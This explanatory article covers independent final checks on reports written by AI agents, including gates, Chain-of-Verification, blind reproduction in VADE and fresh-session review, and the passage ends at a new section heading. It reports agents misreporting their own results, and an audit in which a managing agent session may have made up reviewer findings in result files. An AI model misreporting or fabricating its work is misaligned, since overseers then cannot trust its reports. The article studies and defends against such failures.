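# Independent final checks on reports written by AI agents

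## What an independent final check is

An independent final check is a separate pass over a finished report that compares the text with the records behind it and can block the report's release. The reports are written by AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and then write up what they did. An agent can run an experiment, save the results and still misreport them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) audited 135 papers written by agents and found that they often disagreed with the agents' own files.

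Here, the writer is the model or agent that produces the report, and the checker is the program, model or person that tests the claims in the finished text. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own, such as a number with the quantity it describes. Each claim should be based on a source record, which is a table, log, result file or document.

### A real number in the wrong place

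Suppose an agent has tested three language models on a set of questions, and its evaluation script has saved this table.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Median response time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81.42 | 2.31 |
| B | 86.73 | 3.84 |
| C | 84.07 | 1.96 |

Some hours later the agent drafts a summary: "Model C answered 86.7% of the questions correctly and was also the fastest, at 1.96 seconds." Model C actually scored 84.1%, and the 86.7% belongs to model B. The error is under three points, but it makes model C look best on both measures, when the table shows a trade-off between accuracy and speed.

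A writer working from memory sees nothing wrong. Memory here means everything the writer draws on without looking it up: its conversation, its summaries of earlier work and what it learned in training. If its notes read "best accuracy 86.7%, C fastest", the notes contain both halves of the sentence, and rereading the sentence against them confirms both. The number also looks plausible and has the usual one decimal place. A single lookup of C's accuracy in the table reveals the error.

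In this kind of error, called misattribution, the report assigns a real value to the wrong experiment, metric, run or source. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) collected cases from papers by research agents. One paper reported a score for its proposed method that the files recorded for the baseline, the simpler method it was supposed to beat. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching entry in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

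Models can make such slips even with the table in view. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave fairly small models a table and a question about it, then had a stronger model check the answers for miscited or missing values. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, made at least one such error in 14% of its answers on one set of questions, and in 12.5% when the prompt told it to avoid them. Larger models in the same family did better, so these rates don't show how often the strongest current systems make such errors. A model that had miscited a value often repeated the error, relying more on its own earlier text than on the table.

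### How a writer comes to work from memory

Long tasks make it harder for an agent to write from its records. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for hours produces more than that. The usual remedy is compaction, which Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The software around the model has it summarize the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. When they set the software to compact early, some models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

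*RECAP* (2026) instructs the model to pause and write a concise note, including any critical data, for "another agent that will resume the original task". Afterwards, only the task, the note and the most recent step remain in the context window.

Summarising often loses exact values. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had the model Claude compress 2,000 pharmacological facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length. Claude could then answer 40% of the questions about them. For the other 60%, it replied that it did not have the information, and it invented nothing. But Claude was answering direct questions about single facts. A writer in the middle of a paragraph isn't asked such questions, so may not recognise that a fact is missing. Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. In an experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent that repeatedly overwrote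 its memory with summaries kept between 33% and 56% of twelve facts, compared with about 95% for an agent that could look up the originals.

Summaries can also substitute one fact for another. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent that had identified an 18-inch sideshow performer as Tom Thumb. The summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent then searched for the wrong man. No error message appeared, because every later step was consistent with the summary. Roughly 90% of the failures traced in the paper were omissions rather than substitutions.

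None of this makes an error in the report inevitable. Files on disk survive compaction, and Salle and colleagues found that, for the two models with the largest context windows, task scores hardly depended on when compaction began. An agent that reopens its results file before writing each sentence has lost very little. Compaction loses information that existed only in the conversation. In real user sessions, it dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. "Report the average over all runs, not the best one" is an instruction about how to work, so it is more likely to be lost.

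An agent can also introduce errors when it retypes numbers. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested whether models could copy lists of numbers into a program. On average they reproduced 63% of a list of 100 numbers and 7% of a list of 500. These rates do not carry over to a current writer with a small table, because few results paragraphs contain 500 numbers and some models copied the shorter list perfectly. Still, a program that inserts values directly from the records removes this risk. In the archive for *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), for example, one command regenerates 13 output files, including tables, from the recorded data and compares each with the stored copy byte for byte. However, a writer can still insert the wrong value, such as model B's result in a statement about model C.

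A second reading by the writer is a weak remedy. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, point out that self-criticism helps when the flaw is visible in the text, such as a gap in an argument, and much less when finding it requires a fact from outside the text. The sentence about model C has no visible flaw. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI-scientist systems, likewise say that self-critique and memory help modern agents explore but do not guarantee that a claim has been checked independently.

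### The steps of a gate

A gate is a check whose result decides what happens to the report: release, return to the writer, or referral to a person.

An independent final check begins by freezing the text. If the writer can keep editing while the checker works, the version that passes may differ from the version readers get. A content hash, a short code that a program computes from a file, guards against this because it changes when any character in the file changes. Nam and colleagues lock their input and result tables this way, and the same method works for a draft. In *MIRA*, a system for illustrated research reports (Wu, Tuo and colleagues, 2026), the writer submits its complete draft, and the system delivers the same draft that the gate accepts.

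The checker then extracts the claims. The example sentence contains three: C's accuracy is 86.7%, C's response time is 1.96 seconds, and C is the fastest. The last has no digits and depends on three cells of the table. The check can only catch errors in the claims it extracts. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built extracts numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips plain whole numbers because most are counts, indices or years, so it would miss a false claim of "five runs".

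The hard part of checking a claim is finding its source record, because the same value can occur in many places. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), a framework for financial research agents, has the writer do part of this work. Each number in a draft carries a hidden declaration of the tool call, field or run it came from, and the gate checks only that source, so a matching value from another run does not count. Files that the model wrote or edited do not count as computed results either, even if their contents match a genuine result file, because otherwise a writer could create the evidence for its own claims. For a number derived from others, the gate checks the arithmetic and requires a record for each input.

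The check is possible only if records exist. Of the 24 runnable systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

The checker compares the claim with the record on value, unit, rounding and referent (the thing the number describes). A common rounding rule accepts a printed value v with d decimal places if the recorded value r satisfies |r − v| ≤ 0.5 × 10^(−d). For one decimal place the limit is 0.05, so 84.1 is a fair report of 84.07. Units need a separate comparison, because 0.841 and 84.1% are the same result, while 1.96 milliseconds and 1.96 seconds are not. Looser tolerances miss more errors. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (Singh and Sharma, 2026) describes a business reporting system that reruns the database query behind each number and suppresses the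 number if the two results differ by more than 1%. The system allows this margin because the two calculations take different routes and can round differently. In the example above, a 1% margin would catch 86.7 in place of 84.07 but miss 84.7, a typing error.

The system then decides what to do with the report. If every claim passes, the report goes out. If a claim fails, the report usually goes back to the writer with the reason, and if the checker cannot settle a claim, the claim goes to a person. Retries need a limit. In MIRA, delivery fails when the writer runs out of attempts. The trading gate of Wu and colleagues may instead drop the unsupported measurements and check the rest again, returning a fallback answer if that check also fails. Nam and colleagues halt their whole pipeline when a gate fails, reasoning that every later stage would treat the faulty text as true.

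Any repair is new writing, so the whole text needs a new check. If the writer corrects 86.7% to 84.1% but leaves a later sentence that calls C "the best model on both measures", the report is still wrong. Rewriting a paragraph can also change numbers that were right before. Nam and colleagues describe sample sizes and effect estimates that no longer match the source table for this reason.

Unlike a reviewer that only advises, a gate can withhold a report from release. Such a reviewer may find the error in the example and explain it clearly, but the report can still go out unchanged. An editor that rewrites can fix the sentence, but it then becomes a second writer whose text also needs checking.

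### What a pass establishes

A number in a report has presence if its value occurs somewhere in the source records, and provenance if the value comes from the particular record that the claim describes. The claim "Model C: 86.7%" has presence because 86.73 is in the table, so a checker that only searches for the value will accept it. But the claim lacks provenance, because row C holds 84.07.

Correctness means that the claim is true of the world, which also requires the record to be sound. Suppose the evaluation script silently left out every question on which model C ran out of time. The corrected sentence, "Model C answered 84.1% of the questions correctly", would then have presence and provenance but be false, and comparing the report with the table could not reveal the error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues state this limit for experiments. Singh and Sharma state it for business figures, where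 their check shows that a number matches its declared query but not that the query defines the metric properly.

### Measuring a checker

Take a report with 100 claims, 80 of them well supported and 20 in error, and a checker that certifies 60.

| | Well supported | In error | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Not certified | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Precision is the share of a checker's positive results that are right, so it depends on what counts as positive. If a positive result means "claim certified", precision is 57 out of 60, or 95%. It drops to 17 out of 40, about 43%, if every uncertified claim counts as "error found", because the other 23 uncertified claims are good. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore send uncertified claims to a person and do not treat them as evidence of misconduct.

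Coverage is the share of all claims that the checker certifies, here 60%. Certification recall is the share of well-supported claims that it certifies, here 57 out of 80, or 71%. The detection rate is the share of errors that it finds. If refusing to certify an erroneous claim counts as finding the error, the detection rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Any of these figures can mislead on its own. For example, a checker that certifies nothing has a detection rate of 100% if refusals count, but its coverage is zero.

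Papers in this field use "recall" in two opposite senses. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use it for the share of good claims that a checker certifies. Yang and colleagues, who trained a model to spot miscited table values, use it for the share of errors found. With 90% recall, a checker misses one error in ten under the second definition but could miss every error under the first.

Detection rates are also hard to measure because nobody knows how many errors a real report contains. Researchers therefore often plant errors and count how many the checker finds. Nam and colleagues planted 27, and their programs found all of them, while a language model with a single reviewing prompt found 11. The same team wrote the programs and chose the errors, so we can't assume the programs would catch kinds of error that nobody planted.

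### Ways to separate the checker from the writer

A checker can work without seeing the draft. It uses the records to answer a question, such as "What accuracy did model C reach?", and its answer is then compared with the draft. Because the checker hasn't seen the draft, a wrong number there can't bias its answer.

A checker can instead be independent because it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the report. The same model, in a new session, reads the report and the table but not the notes in which "best accuracy 86.7%" appeared next to "C fastest". It still reads the draft, so confident wording there may influence it.

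A different model can do the check, in the hope that its different training leads to different mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a protocol for economic theory research with AI agents, assigns a separate model to try to break each important claim. These arrangements can be combined, and the word "independent" alone doesn't specify which one is in use. In *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, an independent agent compares every statement in the report with the records before delivery. An agent that is independent in this sense can still run on the same model as the writer.

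The checker can also be a program that looks up row C, or a person with the table open. A program gives the same verdict each time and anyone can rerun it, but it can repeat its programmer's wrong assumption in every verdict. Nam and colleagues assign programs the questions that a lookup or a sum can settle, such as whether a count in the text matches the table. They want a person, or a model that did not write the text, to judge whether a conclusion goes further than the study allows, because that requires interpretation.

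## Chain-of-Verification and blind reproduction: checking without seeing the draft

A model that can see the draft while checking a claim may repeat the draft instead of checking it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hiding the draft prevents this. In Chain-of-Verification, the same model writes and checks, and the two roles differ only in the text it is given.

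### The four steps and their variants

The model first drafts an answer. It then reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, for example, a question might ask when the war started and ended. The model answers the questions and then revises the draft to fit the answers.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four variants of the answering step. Each prompt includes a few worked examples, and the variants differ in what else the model sees.

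| Variant | What the model sees while answering a question |
|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers, without the draft |
| Factored | One question only |
| Factor-and-revise | One question only; a separate prompt then shows the original fact beside the new answer and asks whether they agree |

One of the paper's examples is a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's list included Donald Trump, who was born there, but also Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago, and Michael Bloomberg, who was born in Boston.

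In the joint variant, the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" follows a list that places her in New York. A language model continues the text in its prompt, and "New York" fits that text well. If the model answers "New York", its answer matches the draft and Clinton stays on the list. In the factored variant, the prompt doesn't contain the list. The model answers "Chicago", and the revision step, which shows the draft and the answers together, drops her. It also drops Bloomberg for the same reason, but keeps Trump. The model had been able to give the right birthplaces all along, but failed to do so while writing the list.

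The wording of a question can also reveal the draft's answer. ChatGPT correctly said that the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born on 29 July 1957 when asked for the date, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. On one of the list tasks, 22% of the names in the factored variant's final lists were right with open questions, compared with 19% with yes/no questions. For a report on model C, "What accuracy did model C reach?" is therefore a safer question than "Did model C reach 86.7%?"

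### The 2023 results

The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model that is now several generations old. There were four tasks:

- 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city
- 55 questions asking for members of a Wikipedia category, such as orchids native only to Vietnam
- 418 short factual questions with several-part answers, scored by F1, which combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers given
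- biographies, scored by FactScore, the percentage of stated facts that an automatic fact-checker with access to reference text supports

| | Birthplace lists, names right | Category lists, items right | Short answers, F1 | Biographies, FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 17% | 12% | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 0.48 | 63.7 |
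| Factor-and-revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

The variants that hid the draft did better than the joint variant on every task. On the short answers, hiding the draft added only 0.02, and most of the improvement came from asking verification questions at all. On the category lists, hiding the draft accounted for most of the improvement. The two-step and factored variants performed too similarly to rank with so few list questions.

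The method works partly by deleting content, some of it correct. On the birthplace lists, the two-step variant cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost less correct content under factor-and-revise. They shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, but the share of supported facts rose, so each still contained roughly nine supported facts.

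A model can correct itself without new information because a short question about one person draws out knowledge that a long list does not. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that only about 17% of the names in the birthplace drafts were right, while the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Chain-of-Verification exploits this gap, so it cannot help where the model lacks the knowledge. The biography results hinted at this limit, since PerplexityAI, a system that searches for its facts, scored lower than factor-and-revise overall but did better on very rare facts.

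### Why a false fact survives

Suppose a model learned the wrong formula for a rare drug during training. It gives that formula in the draft and again when answering the verification question. The two answers agree, even though the second wasn't copied from the first, because both rely on what the model learned.

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested Chain-of-Verification on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models answered questions about chemical compounds, first directly and then with Chain-of-Verification. The error rate fell only from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecular formulas and from 31.3% to 29.5% for formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. For crystal symmetry, it rose from 5.8% to 6.0%.

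The same team also built a checker that looks up each formula in a chemical database and, if the formula is wrong, gives the model the recorded one. This cut the formula error rate from 22% to 4%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-5.5 got only 1% of the formulas wrong without the checker, so these results provide little evidence about how much a checker helps a model that already knows the material.

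Polat and colleagues describe the effect of a correction loop with an equation:

e₁ = e₀(1 − d·r) + (1 − e₀)·f·b

Here e₀ and e₁ are the error rates before and after checking, d is the detection rate, and r is the share of detected errors that the model then repairs. The last term covers harm, where f is the share of correct claims that the checker flags and b is the share of those that the model spoils when it rewrites them. For formulas, e₀ was 0.22, d was 0.82 and r was 0.97. If the harm is negligible, the equation gives an e₁ of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

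The high repair rate depends on the database value. Without it, r is only the chance that the model finds the right answer unaided, which is close to zero for a fact it never learned. Polat and colleagues tried a detector that flags an answer when repeated attempts by the model disagree. Adding it raised the detection rate for formation energy from 19% to about 94%, but the final error rate did not improve. The detector also flagged most of the correct answers and supplied no value to replace a wrong one.

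Reports on new experiments are an extreme case. Model C's accuracy had not been measured when the checker was trained, so the checker can only guess at it unless it is given the results table along with the question.

Hiding the draft from a checker and giving it evidence are therefore separate decisions. *MARCH* (2026) does both. One agent answers a question from retrieved documents, another breaks the answer into small questions, and a third answers those questions from the same documents without seeing the original answer.

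### Blind reproduction in VADE

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same combination to whole analyses. VADE is a system of agents that turns company filings, court records and similar sources into exercises for testing and training other agents. Each exercise needs a model answer, called the reference analysis, which VADE checks before it writes the question. The reference analysis corresponds to the report in a final check.

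A worker agent first collects passages from the sources and draws conclusions from them. Programs then check that every quotation appears word for word in its source and that every calculation gives the stated result. About 6% of worker outputs in finance and 9% in law contained a quotation that didn't match its source, and the system had the workers redo those outputs.

A second agent, the reproducer, then receives a packet with three main parts:

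- the objective of the analysis
- the verified evidence passages
- a list of required outputs, labelled "output-001" and so on, each with a neutral description, a value type and a unit

It also gets the field's conventions for units, signs and precision. The packet leaves out the reference analysis, its derivation, the scoring rules and all earlier attempts. The labels are neutral for the same reason that Chain-of-Verification uses open questions. A label such as "decline in margin" would reveal the direction of the first agent's result, so VADE's labels name only what to measure.

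The reproducer must calculate every output, show its working and name the passages it used. It must report a gap when the evidence isn't enough to determine an output. The prompt also forbids inferring facts from what a passage leaves out. For instance, if a passage lists the banks outside a certain category, a bank's absence from the list doesn't prove that it belongs to the category.

A third agent compares the two analyses. For each output, it records an exact match, a match within a preset tolerance, a difference or a missing output, and it may not widen the tolerance to get a match. It then traces every difference that matters to its cause. If the cause is a defect in the reference analysis or its evidence, the work goes back to the step that introduced it. If the reproducer made a mistake, the system starts a fresh reproduction. After two failed repairs of the same conflict, the system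 abandons the exercise.

The third agent also rechecks the evidence when the two analyses agree, because two agents that work from the same passages can share a wrong premise without noticing. For example, both may have read the same table for the wrong year or company.

The comparison exposed defects in the reference analysis or its evidence in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates. These figures exclude disagreements caused by the reproducer's own mistakes. They also don't measure what share of all defects the comparison caught, because both agents may have missed some.

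### Recomputing or reading critically

Chen and colleagues tested whether careful reading would find 133 defects that reproduction had exposed. They gave the unrepaired analyses and the evidence to an inspector, an agent on the same model that was instructed to find what was wrong. A second inspector then reviewed each case with access to the first one's findings. Together, the inspectors identified 57% of the defects. For another 11%, they questioned the right item but gave the wrong reason, and they missed the remaining 32%.

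The inspectors found most of the numerical errors, missing evidence and errors of scope, but they missed the problem in 16 of 28 analyses that were internally consistent even though the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. Someone who follows an argument step by step can accept every step without asking where a different starting point would have led. The reproducer never sees the argument, so it sometimes reaches the other answer, and comparing the two answers shows the difference. A reader in a fresh session would not see the writer's conversation, but it would still see the argument.

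However, the test favours reproduction because the sample contained only defects that reproduction had already found, which excluded any that a reader would catch and a reproducer would miss. VADE's own records suggest that there are many such defects. A later review, which compares the question, the reference analysis and the scoring rules, sent back 44.5% of the finished finance exercises at least once. The most common fault was a mismatch between the question and the scoring rules, such as a required item that the question didn't mention. A reproducer sees neither text and so would miss the mismatch. Similarly, an agent that recomputes a report's numbers without seeing its prose can't tell whether the prose exaggerates them.

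Reproduction also depends on who selects the evidence. In one banking exercise, the reproducer confirmed the reference answer, but a source outside its packet supported a different answer that the question allowed. Similarly, if the packet for model C contains only the summary table, a blind checker will confirm 84.1%, even if the evaluation script left out the questions on which C ran out of time. Including the log of every question would give the checker a chance to notice the omission.

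*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own agent system, raises another objection. A second agent of similar ability that solves the whole problem again can make a new series of errors, leaving the main agent with two doubtful answers to reconcile. Apodex therefore gives its checkers narrower tasks than its writers. In VADE, the reproducer's task falls between solving the whole problem and doing a narrow check. It redoes the full analysis but doesn't have to search for evidence or decide which outputs to report.

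Recomputing seems most worthwhile for claims that involve a calculation or a choice of what to include, especially if the report's main conclusion depends on them. For a number in a single table cell, a lookup is enough.

These checks can require a lot of computation. In the chemistry experiment, Chain-of-Verification took four model calls per answer, compared with an average of 1.75 for the database checker, which calls the model again only when it finds an error. The factored variant needs a separate prompt for every question, although these can run in parallel. The median VADE exercise used 24.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. About a third went to building the evidence and the reference analysis, reproducing and comparing it, and the later reviews and repairs.

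### When two valid methods give different numbers

A report and a recomputed value can differ without either being wrong. In one example from *VADE*, the question is how much more the profit margin of Public Storage, a self-storage company, fell in the second quarter of 2026 than over the first half of the year. The company publishes margins rounded to one decimal place, which show a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the quarter and 0.5 over the half-year, a gap of 0.7. The dollar amounts give falls of 1.24 and 0.48 points, a gap of 0.76.

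Both calculations are sound, but a checker that applies the usual rounding rule would reject 0.7, because 0.76 rounds to 0.8. VADE's scoring rules use 0.7 and also accept 0.76 if the answer labels it as a cross-check from the dollar amounts.

Such differences distorted a check in the chemistry experiment. One of the properties was the band gap, which describes how readily a material conducts electricity. The reference database held values from a type of calculation that gives lower figures than laboratory measurements. A simple comparison flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct laboratory values. Once Polat and colleagues accepted values from either method, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. A final check without this allowance would have sent correct reports back for revision.

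The remedy is to settle the method, units and tolerance before anyone compares the results, because a checker that could choose them afterwards could explain away almost any difference. When a disagreement shows that the report did not specify its method, the writer should state it in the text, and the changed claim needs a new check. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of test problems in theoretical physics, follows a similar rule. Its reviewers accept equivalent methods, but whenever the wording of a problem changes, a solver who sees only the new wording has to attempt it again.

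## Cross-Context Review: the same model in a fresh session

A checker that never sees the draft can't judge its wording. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested a method that shows the checker the draft but not the conversation that produced it. The model that wrote the text reviews it in a new session, given only the text and a request to look for errors.

The hypothesis is that the original conversation anchors the review, meaning that earlier information biases later judgements. When a model finishes a report, its context window may still hold the instructions, its intermediate reasoning and the choices it made, and most of this supports the report as written. A fresh session removes all of it, and Song estimates that a review session takes only about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more for a typical session that produces the work.

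### Earlier evidence on self-review

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer questions, criticise their own answers and then answer again, with no outside information. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but their software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision once the answer was right. Without that check, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

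Those models date from 2023, and the result no longer holds in general. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models gain from a second pass, especially when an answer is easy to verify. On logic puzzles where the model can test its solution against a formula, the second pass removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, including some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a reading test, but for only 10 of 28 on mathematics problems.

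Zhang also points out that revision is riskier when the first draft is mostly right, as Polat and colleagues' equation implies. If 95% of a report's claims are right, introducing errors into 2% of those claims cancels the benefit of correcting 38% of the wrong ones.

None of these experiments isolates the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, came closer by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Models often corrected the user but let the same mistake stand in their own text. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

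blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 45% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second has a blind spot of 50%. The average across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction, while examples for reasoning models often do. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

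The 64.5% comes from planted errors, so it is weak evidence of how many real mistakes a fresh session would catch. Tsui also showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if someone else had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

Reasoning does not remove every such effect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models, including reasoning models, tend to rate the same output more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn than when it appears in a new conversation.

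A model's preference for its own writing can also survive the move to a new session. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries without saying who had written them. The models favoured their own summaries over those by other models and by people. There was no shared conversation, so the preference must come from the text itself. These models are old too, and a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this justifies much of the preference in capable models. Some unjustified preference remained, but long reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

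### How the experiment worked

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, in separate sessions, for a total of 150. Every artifact received one error of each type:

- a wrong fact
- an internal contradiction
- something that would fail in its real setting
- a passage that readers could misunderstand
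- an omission

For example, one piece of code counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited OpenAI instead of Anthropic with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

Claude Opus 4.6 also did the reviewing, under four conditions that differed in what it saw.

| Condition | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Self-review | The conversation that produced the artifact |
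| Repeated self-review | The same conversation, including a first review |
| New session with the request | The user's original request and the artifact |
| Fresh-session review | The artifact only |

Each condition covered all 30 artifacts in three separate runs, for a total of 360 reviews across all conditions. The reviewer listed the location, description and error type of each finding.

A program then matched findings to planted errors using a points system. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up that adds review by a different model, gives the exact rule. A finding earns three points if it names the same line as the error, or one point if it is within five lines. It earns up to four points for sharing keywords with the description of the error, and one point for naming the right type. A finding needs at least two points to count as a match.

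A finding therefore counts as a detection if it gives the right line number, even if it describes a different problem on that line. A finding that identifies a real defect counts as a false alarm if Song didn't plant that defect. The keywords came from Korean text, while many fresh-session reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of their correct findings, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

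### The results and their revision

In the table, a positive result means "error found", so precision is the share of findings that match a planted error.

| Condition | Findings per review | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-session review | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Self-review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
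| Repeated self-review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

F1 combines precision P and detection rate D into one figure:

F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

Suppose a reviewer reports four findings about an artifact with five errors, and two of the findings are correct. Precision is 50%, the detection rate is 40% and F1 is 44%. F1 gives more weight to the lower of the other two figures, so a reviewer that reports a single correct finding has a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 20%, but an F1 of only 33%. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the results, so applying the formula to the averages in the table gives slightly different values.

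The first version of *Cross-Context Review* claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives and ranked ahead of them in every run. Song has since withdrawn most of this. The significance tests had used only the first run, in which fresh-session review reached an F1 of 37.2%. That score fell to 25.0% in the second run, behind self-review at 28.6%, and to 23.7% in the third.

When Song averaged the runs and left out one with doubtful records, Cross-Context Review's lead over a single self-review shrank to 1.5 points (p = 0.26). A gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. The lead over a new session with the request also fell just short of significance. Only the lead over repeated self-review remained significant, at 28.6% to 21.7% (p = 0.004).

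Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation. The prompt Song specified for the second self-review told the model to concentrate on points it had not raised before. If the model followed that instruction, it would have skipped errors it had already found, which would lower its score even without anchoring. In the first run, the two self-reviews together matched 53 of the 150 errors, while fresh-session review matched 56. But that was by far its best run, and it matched only 37 and 29 errors in the other two.

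Fresh sessions also found many of the same errors as self-review. When a self-review was paired with a fresh-session review, both caught about 60% of the errors that either one caught. For two fresh-session reviews, the figure was 52%. So removing the conversation doesn't seem to have directed the model to a different set of errors. Claude Opus 4.6 may have only a small blind spot, like the reasoning models in Tsui's experiment, but Song didn't measure this.

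Starting a fresh session takes little effort, and it seems a better place for a second review than the original conversation. However, the experiment does not establish that it works better than a single review in the original conversation.

### Errors in the checker's own records

The revision followed an audit of the experiment's files. The reviews ran inside Claude Code, a coding agent, and the session managing them copied the findings into result files without keeping the reviewers' raw output. In the third run of self-review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files. The script may have been an awkward way of copying genuine findings, or the model may have made up the findings while writing it. Song could not tell which and excluded the run.

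Excluding this run changed a main result. Its F1 was 19.4%, well below the other two self-review runs. With it included, fresh-session review would have been significantly better than self-review (p = 0.043). The other runs have no raw output either, so Song describes them as unverified, not as clean.

The audit also found a citation error. The first version credited Tsui with showing that the blind spot grows from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks become more complex. According to Song, neither figure is in Tsui's paper, which reports a blind spot of similar size across model families and scales.

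The draft had already been through several fresh-session reviews. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that didn't match the tables. A later one, focused on references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The misquoted figures still reached the published version. A reviewer without Tsui's paper could not know that 45.2% isn't in it. The claim that fresh-session review won every run conflicted with the experiment's own results, and checking nine or twelve averages would have exposed it.

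A checker's findings are also claims, so they need source records. For each review, a gate should save the exact prompt, the unedited output, the model's name and the time. Software outside the agent's control should write this log, for the same reason that Vibe-Trading does not accept files written by the model as evidence. Otherwise the log can show a pass for a review that never took place or had a different result.

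### Too weak to serve alone as a gate

No condition found even 30% of the planted errors. The average fresh-session review found 1.4 of the five. It did better on the errors Song had classed as critical, but still found only 40% of them. By type, it found 48% of the wrong facts and 13% of the errors that would cause trouble in a real setting.

A gate could not rely on such a reviewer. If it released each report once the writer had addressed the reviewer's findings, most of the errors would remain. If it blocked every report with a finding, it would probably block nearly all of them, because the average review also made 3.1 complaints that matched no planted error. The experiment didn't measure how often a sound report would pass, because every artifact contained errors.

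The faults in the matching program make the exact rates uncertain. The reviewers' task was also harder than a final check needs to be, because they received no source records. A fresh session that has the results table can look up model C's accuracy instead of judging whether 86.7% sounds right. Song did not test that arrangement, so the low rates can't be assumed to apply to it.

The evidence also comes from one author's preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, and from one model working on Korean software material. The planted errors also weaken the test of the hypothesis. The model inserted them in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning in their favour. When an agent makes its own mistake, the conversation often contains the steps that led to it, and a reviewer that reads those steps may accept them again. A fresh session might help more with such mistakes,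 but testing this would require errors that the writer made while working.

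## Cross-model review: how much a second model adds

Even in a fresh session, a reviewer running on the writer's model may get the same facts wrong as the writer, whereas a different model might not. Song tested this idea in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reusing the 30 artifacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and the 150 errors planted in them.

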